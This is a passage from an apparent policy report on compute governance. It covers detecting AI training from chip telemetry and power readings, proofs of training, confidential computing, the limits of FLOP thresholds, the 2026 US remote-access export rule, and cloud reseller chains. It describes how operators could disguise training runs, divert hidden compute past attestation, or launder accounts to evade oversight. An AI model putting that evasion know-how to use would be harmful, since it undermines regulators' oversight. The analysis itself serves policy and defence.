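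The disguises often worked at first. The original classifier caught as little as 6 percent of the training under one early disguise. After retraining on the disguises, it caught all of them, but a real evader would presumably try something new. When the researchers left one family of disguises at a time out of the retraining, the classifier caught 92.2 percent of the unfamiliar disguises on average. It did worst against evaders who knew how it worked and could design jobs around its weaknesses. Before retraining, such jobs escaped up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of these tricks, it caught between 43 and 87 percent of the training that used the others. A regulator would therefore have to keep the classifier it uses secret and update it often.

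The same study found that training spread over several chips was harder to hide, with at least 99.6 percent detection, because the evader also had to disguise the traffic between chips. This is encouraging, since frontier training always uses many chips. But the study tested machines with at most eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips in a cloud controls its own software but not the machine, so the cloud provider can trust what it reads. A company that owns its chips could send the regulator invented figures or replay a recording of permitted work. To prevent this, the telemetry study calls for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. A cooperative cloud provider could therefore use the classifier sooner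 than a government that distrusts the chips' owner.

Instead of reading the chip's counters, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. A verifier who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the chip's own figures, but somebody has to install and guard the probe.

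They also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. When retrained on three of the methods, the classifier detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, with one exception. That was LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, diluted with ordinary inference. The classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update raised that to at least 98 percent, but the researchers wrote the rule knowing which disguise it had to detect, so it may work less well on others. The test was also easier because every training recording contained at least one complete update. A run with slower steps would need a longer recording.

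The four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a month's work would take from about six weeks to more than three months. A frontier developer in a race could hardly accept that delay, but someone fine-tuning an existing model could, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to research that Ansari cites. Classification therefore works best against large training runs and worst against small jobs that alter a finished model, some of which matter a great deal for safety.

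### Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason, inference is an essential part of training. The discussion so far has assumed that the two are separate activities. The model uses inference to generate many attempts at a problem, such as a proof or a piece of code. A grader scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make the better ones more likely.

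The FLOP formulas give a feel for the proportions. Say the model generates *r* tokens for every token that the developer uses in an update. Generation takes 2*N* operations per token and the update takes 6*N*, so the share of the work that is inference is

2*r* / (2*r* + 6) = *r* / (*r* + 3).

If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, inference is a quarter of the computation. If the model generates four tokens for each one the developer keeps, inference is 57 percent, and at ten it is 77 percent. Inference usually takes an even larger share of chip time, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

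A chip in such a run might look like a chatbot server for most of the day. The telemetry study tested a similar disguise, in which training was diluted with between two and 20 times as much inference. Before the researchers retrained it, the classifier detected only about half of the runs in the round that included this disguise. After retraining, it detected 87 to 100 percent of them without having seen the particular disguise, so the mixture is detectable, at least on single chips. But a mixture that counted as evasion in that test is ordinary practice in reinforcement learning.

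Developers can also run generation and weight updates on separate chips. A classifier that labels the generating chips "inference" would be correct, but an overseer who relied on it would undercount the compute used in the training run. To avoid this, the overseer would have to notice that those chips keep receiving new weights, or require the developer to declare the chips as part of the run.

Reinforcement learning has grown beyond a small final step in training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that the work after a model's initial training has become increasingly important and resource-intensive since late 2024. They also mention synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, so it also comes from inference. A rule that regulates training but leaves inference unregulated will become harder to apply each year, however good the classifier is.

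### Metering, proofs of training and confidential computing

An overseer who wants more than a probability needs evidence from the chip or the developer. The simplest evidence would be a reading from an on-chip meter, and Ansari compares three designs. Adapting the H100's internal counters, which already track FLOP, would be cheapest, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware could probably interfere with them. Scattering thousands of small meters across the chip provides many backups but leaves each one exposed to physical attack. A flexHEG's single guarded processor is easier to protect, but its security then depends entirely on its sealed enclosure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

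A trustworthy meter would prove how much arithmetic a chip had done, but not which model the arithmetic was for, or whether ten chips had contributed to the same training run or to ten separate ones. The overseer would also need meters on all the relevant chips, since a single unmetered building could be used for a secret run.

A proof of training connects the arithmetic to a particular model. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next. If a fraction *f* of the intervals are false and the inspector repeats *m* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

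1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If 5 percent of the intervals are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, saved 10,000 intervals. Repeating 60 of them would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or three weeks on 100 H100s. The inspector therefore needs a computing cluster, though a small one by the industry's standards.

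The calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the check. But because of small rounding differences between chips, an honest repeat won't match exactly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a cheating developer could try to exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting data and code designed to fool such partial repeats among its open research problems. Both sides must also trust the cluster, because the inspector will handle the developer's weights and data on it. Even a perfect proof for one run doesn't rule out another that the developer never mentioned. To check for undeclared runs, the overseer has to add up the declared work and compare it with everything the chips could have done.

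Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. At launch, the chip also takes a digital fingerprint of the software and puts it in an attestation, which proves that a genuine chip loaded that program. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology to offer AI services whose operators can't read users' messages. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve confidential computing, but not on-chip meters.

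The attestation depends on several assumptions:

- The chipmaker has kept its signing keys safe. Anyone who can use them could forge attestations for a chip that doesn't exist.
- The protected area is secure. Researchers have broken several earlier versions, and the designers mainly had dishonest software in mind, not an owner with a laboratory and physical access to the chip.
- The fingerprint covers everything that affects the program's behavior. An outside audit of WhatsApp's system stressed settings that fell outside it.
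- The program does what its developer claims. The fingerprint identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe.

Even if all of these hold, the attestation covers only one program, so the operator could run a second, undeclared program on the same chip. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data center with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverts 1 percent of that capacity and the chips run at full speed, the hidden work reaches 10^24 FLOP, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 100 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take over nine months, which a patient operator might accept. Closing the gap requires a check on the whole chip, such as a meter or a power reading, to show that the attested work accounts for all the activity.

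### The tools that treaties need are the least ready

Of the 20 hardware mechanisms in Ansari's review, seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims, and seven enforce rules. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, workload classification with a cooperative provider, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
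| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer identity checks, classification that resists evasion |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proofs of training, attestation of AI workloads, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Approval of a training run by several governments' cryptographic keys |

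The review's main finding is that the tools a treaty between rival powers would need most are still at the research stage. These are on-chip metering, proofs of training and enforcement built into the hardware. A national regulator needs them less, because it can demand a cloud company's records and punish the company if they are false. But a treaty inspector has to check a government that controls the building, the staff and perhaps the chip factory.

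Ansari argues that treaty hardware would be secure enough if breaking into it left evidence, as with the seals and records that nuclear inspectors use. A state could pry open a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. A hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacturing is the bigger danger, since it would affect every chip in the production run.

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not hardware tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The review found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but later papers have reported some. The 2026 experiments make classification look more promising, but they don't help with building a secure meter.

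### What a FLOP total leaves out

Suppose that the hardware problems are solved and an overseer can rely on every reading. The total for a training run is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. For illustration, assume that the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed and ran for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds:

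16,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 6.05 × 10^6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold, which the run would have crossed on its nineteenth day.

Utilization is the easiest input to get wrong. The same paper reports that accelerator utilization in training often approaches 80 percent, but it doesn't define this as a share of peak arithmetic. Nvidia's standard utilization counter measures the share of time a chip is doing any work, however slowly. Putting 80 percent into the formula would double the total to 7.7 × 10^25. If the true share of peak is between 30 and 50 percent, the total is between 2.9 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25. An error of that size doesn't matter for this run, but it would for one close to the threshold.

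Even an exact total of training compute is a weak guide to what the model can do, because it doesn't depend on the content of the data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Two runs of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, one on general web pages and one that added a large archive of virology experiments, would produce the same meter reading but could differ greatly in risk.

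The total also doesn't reflect algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a developer gets from each operation. Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. If the compute required halved every year, a model that takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with less than 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Ansari also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a low training total of its own.

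Models can also improve after training, often by spending more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues mention a model of only 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, once its users let it combine many attempts. Tools also help. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A measure of total training compute doesn't capture any of these gains. Most of these authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in what regulators monitor, but the examples don't depend on their affiliation.

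Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Ansari cites work showing that models well below the current thresholds can pose serious risks, and that a limit low enough to catch them would also catch much harmless academic and business research. A FLOP total is best used to pick out the few developers a regulator should examine closely, since it is available early, sometimes before training has finished. Determining whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires testing the model itself.

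### Can a chip report its work without revealing it?

Developers have good reasons to dislike workload reporting, since the size and timing of a training run are trade secrets and the data may include private information about customers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity. A system built to monitor a few dangerous training runs could later be used to monitor everyone who rents a chip.

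According to the telemetry study, its classifier receives readings of power, temperature and memory use, but no weights, data or code. This is a fair but incomplete answer to the worry that an inspector would read a company's files, because physical signals can leak content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from such signals. Gloria Z notes that a chip's performance counters have also exposed secrets inside confidential computing systems.

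The risk probably grows with the detail of the measurements, so regulators have a reason to collect as little as they can. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256. That still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, compared with one a second in the telemetry study. A regulator could also have the classifier run inside the data center and send out only its conclusion, not the detailed readings.

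Confidential computing could extend the same idea to the model itself. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could run safety evaluations without direct access to the weights. The evaluations would run in the protected area, and only the results would leave it. An AI service could also prove, without revealing any requests, that every request passes through a safety filter. Gloria Z therefore thinks verification may not require giving up privacy.

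That is too hopeful for now, given the weaknesses of the hardware. Any useful check also has to reveal some information, and a rival learns something even from a yes-or-no answer about training. Limiting who has to report may be better protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* restricts its proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt a university laboratory or a small company.

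## What if a chip is where it should be but serves a restricted customer?

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, could not buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without an American license, but in 2025 it was using about 2,300 of them over the internet to train AI systems for finance and science. The chips were in an Indonesian data center and belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) takes this case from the Wall Street Journal and adds several others. In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, arranged to use 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud company in a deal worth $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centers. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American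 technology through cloud services in third countries.

All of these arrangements would have passed a location check because, as far as anyone has reported, the chips were where their owners said they were.

The rentals were also legal when the companies made them, as Tan wrote in May 2026. Since November 2023, American law has required exporters to get a license before supplying the chips to a company headquartered in China or to its foreign subsidiaries, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) explains. But a company that rents computing time receives the results of a chip's work rather than the chip itself, and sending those results didn't require a license.

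For a developer, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them, because training a large model doesn't require having the chips on site, as some uses such as autonomous weapons do. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for AI chips fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but a company that can rent chips lawfully has much less reason to smuggle them. According to Tan, Chinese customers have already reserved much of the region's computing power under five- to seven-year contracts.

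### What the remote-access rule covers

The American government's response is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the remote-access rule. It concerns data centers "wherever located" and applies based on where their customers have their headquarters. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it too narrowly, as a restriction on data centers in countries under American arms embargoes. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026 as an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once while the bureau collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027.

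Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Restricted customers here are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of the more than 20 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts. The bureau will decide license applications case by case.

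A supplier can't protect itself by not asking who a data center's customers are. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the bureau expects suppliers to obtain the data center's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier bears this risk even though it is hard to find out who owns a customer.

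The questions about ownership may cover more than the license requirement does. Suppose a Beijing start-up moves its headquarters to Singapore but keeps its Chinese owners. The checks should reveal the owners, and the bureau says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the requirement in terms of headquarters alone, in which case the move might be enough to escape it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in the restricted countries.

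The rule also applies after delivery. A data center might buy chips to serve a Malaysian bank and switch them two years later to a Chinese AI company. The bureau treats this change of use as a "transfer" within the country, even though the chips never leave their racks. Whoever owns or operates the chips must get a license first, even if they took no part in the original import.

The bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centers" to work out whether a data center is over the limit. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer across two buildings that it runs as one, though the definition may not catch every form of divided use.

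A restricted customer can benefit from the chips without logging in to them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training or provides models to such a company. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a Malaysian firm to do the training and send back the weights. But the bureau will have to clarify how broadly "provides models" applies. Read literally, the phrase might cover a Malaysian start-up that trains a customer-service model and sells it to a Chinese airline among many other buyers.

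One exception covers computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or posts, as in an online shop or a social media feed. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. The exception could be valuable to Alibaba, a large online retailer, and ByteDance, which made its name by recommending short videos. It will also be hard to police, because recommender systems need training too, so detecting training on these chips would not prove a breach. Katten adds that the exception is in some doubt, because the rule's preamble says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

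Other data centers that were already providing significant computing power to restricted customers have the same 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it plans to buy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the transition.

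The rule also requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

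The country and customer requirements cover different cases. A supplier would now need a license to send new chips to INF Tech's Indonesian data center even if the data center had no Chinese customers. Tencent's provider is in Japan, which is not on the list, so only the customer requirement applies there. That requirement has no exemption for American operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but would need one to rent more than the threshold amount to Alibaba.

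A signed reply from a chip helps little with any of this. If a data center has 5,000 B200s and declares that only 300 of them serve Chinese customers, location checks could confirm that all 5,000 are present, but not how many serve Chinese customers. The rule therefore depends on contracts, customer records and the operator's honesty. The bureau also says it will watch for host countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls.

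### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

According to National Law Review, a data center exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s each. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold.

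TPP can also be turned into training compute. Because it is peak speed multiplied by bit length, dividing by 16 gives the combined peak speed of all the chips for training with 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.

If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

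The answer is about the same for 758 H100s and 334 B200s, because a faster chip has a proportionally higher TPP. A developer could typically get up to twice as many operations from the same chips by training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

For comparison, the legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The table assumes that training is 16-bit and runs at 40 percent of peak speed, and that INF Tech's Blackwells were B200s.

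| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the rule's threshold | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| INF Tech: 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Tencent: 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 9 days | 12 weeks |

Both rentals are far above the rule's threshold. Published accounts of the Alibaba and ByteDance cases don't give the number of chips, but a company training its most advanced language model would almost certainly need more than 758 H100s.

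The 2,300 Blackwells in INF Tech's share of a data center could have trained a very capable model, if not the best. In about seven months of uninterrupted training, they could have supplied the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B. INF Tech could not have kept up with the leaders, because the chips' combined peak speed equals that of about 5,200 H100s, roughly a twentieth of what a frontier developer typically has. Tan, however, cites the view that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

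A customer just under the threshold would struggle to train such a model from scratch. The run would take more than a year to pass the EU's threshold, and by then better chips and methods would probably have made it a poor use of money. But if fine-tuning takes 1 percent of the original compute, a customer at the limit could fine-tune a model the size of Llama 3 405B in about two weeks. The rule also allows the customer to run finished models for its own users.

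The limit applies to computing capacity at any one time, not to total work. Over a five-year contract, the same 758 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, probably across many small projects.

Tan had suggested reviewing licenses only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The bureau chose a much lower limit, which partly protects against customers who divide their work among several providers. But the lower limit also means that many more data centers have to investigate their customers, and more of them will apply for licenses. Tan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the bureau already strained by its work on hardware exports.

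It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of them at a data center combined. Suppose five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s from the same data center. None is near the limit alone, but together they use 1,000 chips, or nearly 16 million TPP. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests adding the five together. Katten refers to a single restricted company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. The difference could matter a great deal to a cloud company with many small Chinese customers.

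### Were some of the rentals already illegal?

The bureau now says that a 2023 control already covered some rentals. That control requires a license to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The bureau reads this to include chips for a data center where such a company is the purchaser, or is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It tells companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

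The reading has some logic, since a data center that buys 2,000 chips to rent to one Chinese customer for five years has, in an ordinary sense, bought them for that customer. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance that providing computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit anything to the user. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A cloud company in 2025 probably could not have learned of this reading from what the bureau had published.

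INF Tech's position under the older control would depend on its share of the Indonesian data center, which the published accounts don't give. If it used more than half, the bureau might say that the chip supplier had needed a license. That claim is about the supplier and was made a year later, and no court appears to have tested it. The statement that these rentals were legal when made therefore needs a small qualification, but it still fairly describes how the government applied the law at the time.

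The older test depends on what share of a data center a customer uses, and the new one depends on how much computing power the customer uses. A Chinese company that uses 49 percent of a data center with 10,000 B200s passes the older test, even though it is at about fifteen times the new threshold. A Chinese company that uses all of a data center with 600 H100s fails the older test but stays below the new threshold.

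In November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The figure resembles the bureau's older test, which may be why Nvidia chose it. An operator can follow Nvidia's instruction and still easily break the new rule.

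### Can export law regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the bureau its power to control the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer doesn't obviously move any of these. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the bureau responds by treating remote access as a form of diversion, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses remotely can raise the same concerns as a chip shipped to China.

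Some parts of the rule have a stronger legal basis than others. The bureau has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them, so it can probably refuse to let new chips go to a data center that will serve a restricted customer. Months before the rule, Tan wrote that the bureau could already impose such conditions on chip exports but had not done so. Calling a change of customer a "transfer" is harder to justify when the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. The 90-day deadline for existing services seems to have the weakest basis. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licenses for those services would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that would make a license necessary.

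The bureau's own past conduct weakens its case. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it believed that it needed a new law. The announcement of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also takes the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it at all. (The phrase "Super Intelligence" comes from an executive order, under which official documents use it in place of "artificial intelligence".)

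The bill would remove most of the doubt. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would extend the bureau's authority to foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, including over the internet. If the bureau then issued regulations, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had licenses, and could face civil and criminal penalties if they didn't.

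An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, but it had not become law by November 18, 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A legally doubtful rule can still change behavior. A foreign data center that challenged it in an American court would be suing the agency that decides whether it gets its next shipment of chips. So many operators will probably comply or apply for a license, at least until someone with enough at stake brings a case.

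### The argument over cloud controls

Supporters of restricting rentals argue that it's inconsistent to bar a Chinese company from owning 2,000 Blackwells on security grounds but let it use 2,000 Blackwells in Indonesia for as long as it likes. Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export control system. Supporters also argue that American companies have invested billions of dollars in their models, and that rented American chips could help Chinese competitors catch up sooner and perhaps at lower cost. Nvidia counters that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both could be true, since a developer can rely on Nvidia's chips and still take customers from American AI companies.

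The objection to cloud controls with the clearest precedent is that China may retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China could apply the same pressure again, because it makes 93 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the American defense industry needs. Supporters of cloud controls can reply that China might retaliate against any control that works, and that a government that always backed down would soon have no controls left. That is true, but the magnets would still be hard to replace.

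Another worry is that cloud controls are, in Tan's description, a lever that the administration can pull only once. If Washington waits, it can threaten to cut off rentals when China's AI development looks more dangerous. If it acts early, it loses that threat for a small gain and gives Beijing another reason to build its own chip industry. The counterargument is that easy rentals reduce American leverage now, because a Chinese company that can rent the best chips has less need of a license to buy slightly worse ones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those licenses give Washington more bargaining power if Chinese companies can't get the same computing power elsewhere.

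The remote-access rule also weakens the comparison with a lever, because the bureau reviews each application separately and can approve more of them when relations improve and fewer when they worsen. Beijing would still want to reduce its dependence, but it has been telling Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips for some time, regardless of cloud controls.

Some argue that rentals help American intelligence, and that the United States may learn less about Chinese developers' progress if they stop renting. Cloud providers generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. However, this argument applies mainly to American providers, and the best-documented deals went through data centers in Indonesia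 and Japan. Tan himself thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because Washington can collect less there. The United States would therefore lose relatively little intelligence from a rule about foreign data centers, though how much these companies reveal now is not public.

Finally, data centers may turn to Chinese chips. Checking customers costs money, and turning them away costs more. An operator in Thailand with many Chinese customers might decide that Huawei's chips are less trouble, and Thailand might adopt Chinese technical standards along with the hardware. This is difficult now because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. Third-country data centers also account for a smaller share of new construction than American ones. But Tan cites a forecast that the Southeast Asian market for data center space rented to companies for their own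 servers will grow 42 percent faster than the market in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. The rule will therefore probably lose few buyers at first and more as Chinese supply improves. Host governments may object sooner, because they lose revenue under a rule they had no part in making.

On balance, the consistency argument is persuasive for large rentals. It makes little sense to spend years tracking smugglers who move a few hundred chips at a time while a restricted customer openly rents 15,000. The argument is much less persuasive for a customer renting 800 H100s, because controlling that rental would improve security only slightly and require nearly as much paperwork from the provider. The bureau could reduce that burden by approving small applications quickly, if it has the staff.

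### Data centers inside the United States

National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from data centers in the United States. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas is none of these. The remote-access rule would therefore not prevent Tencent from renting 15,000 B200s, the number it arranged to use in Japan, from an American provider. The greater distance from China would hardly matter for training.

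The gap is even wider for a Chinese company with an American subsidiary. Tan notes that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. By this account, the subsidiary could buy chips, install them in an American data center and let engineers in China use them remotely, although other laws might apply.

It is unclear how many Chinese companies already rent compute in the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but finds much less information about this than about renting in Southeast Asia. The obvious deterrents are that American agencies may be able to watch a company train its most valuable model in the United States, and that a new law could cut off its access. A start-up working on financial software may not mind these risks, but a company with military customers would.

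If the foreign route closes, some customers will probably switch to the domestic one. The American government would have more legal and practical ways to find out what they were doing, but they would still have the computing power that export controls are supposed to deny them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau close both routes together. Until Congress passes it or something similar, a provider may need a license to rent a Chinese company 758 H100s in Japan but not 15,000 B200s in Texas.

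## Who is behind a cloud account?

A rule about restricted customers works only if someone in the supply chain knows who the customer is. A developer can rent a thousand chips from a reseller without dealing with the company that owns them, so the owner may never learn who the developer is.

### How the chain hides the user

In the simplest case, one company owns the chips, runs the building and rents computing time directly to the developer. In other cases, as many as five parties may share this work.

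| Party | Role | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the servers, often with borrowed money | Who leases them and for how much | Who uses them |
| Data-center operator | Supplies the building, power and cooling | Whose servers are in the building and how much power they draw | Whose jobs run on them |
| Cloud provider | Divides the chips among accounts and bills for them | The account holder, the payments and the chip-hours used | Whether the account holder is the real user |
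| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it on | Its own customers | Whether they sell it on again |
| End user | Runs the work | What the work is and who it is for | Sometimes, who owns the chips |

Each contract identifies only the next party in the chain. The reason is often innocent, since a reseller that gave the cloud provider its customer list might lose those customers to the provider. But someone who wants to stay hidden can buy from whichever seller in the chain asks the fewest questions.

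The cloud provider is in the best position to notice a problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that providers already collect billing records and basic technical data, which show how much compute a customer uses and probably whether it is training a large model. But if the account belongs to a reseller, these records may identify the reseller rather than the company using the compute.

Account laundering can hide who is renting chips or who is using a model. In a hidden rental, a restricted customer uses chips through a front company or a chain of resellers. In hidden model use, the customer opens false accounts with an AI company and uses its finished model, so it doesn't need the chips.

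### Megaspeed

Nvidia put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on its no-sale list. Investigators have been looking into the company since 2024 but haven't publicly established who used its chips, so it is unclear whether this is a case of hidden rental.

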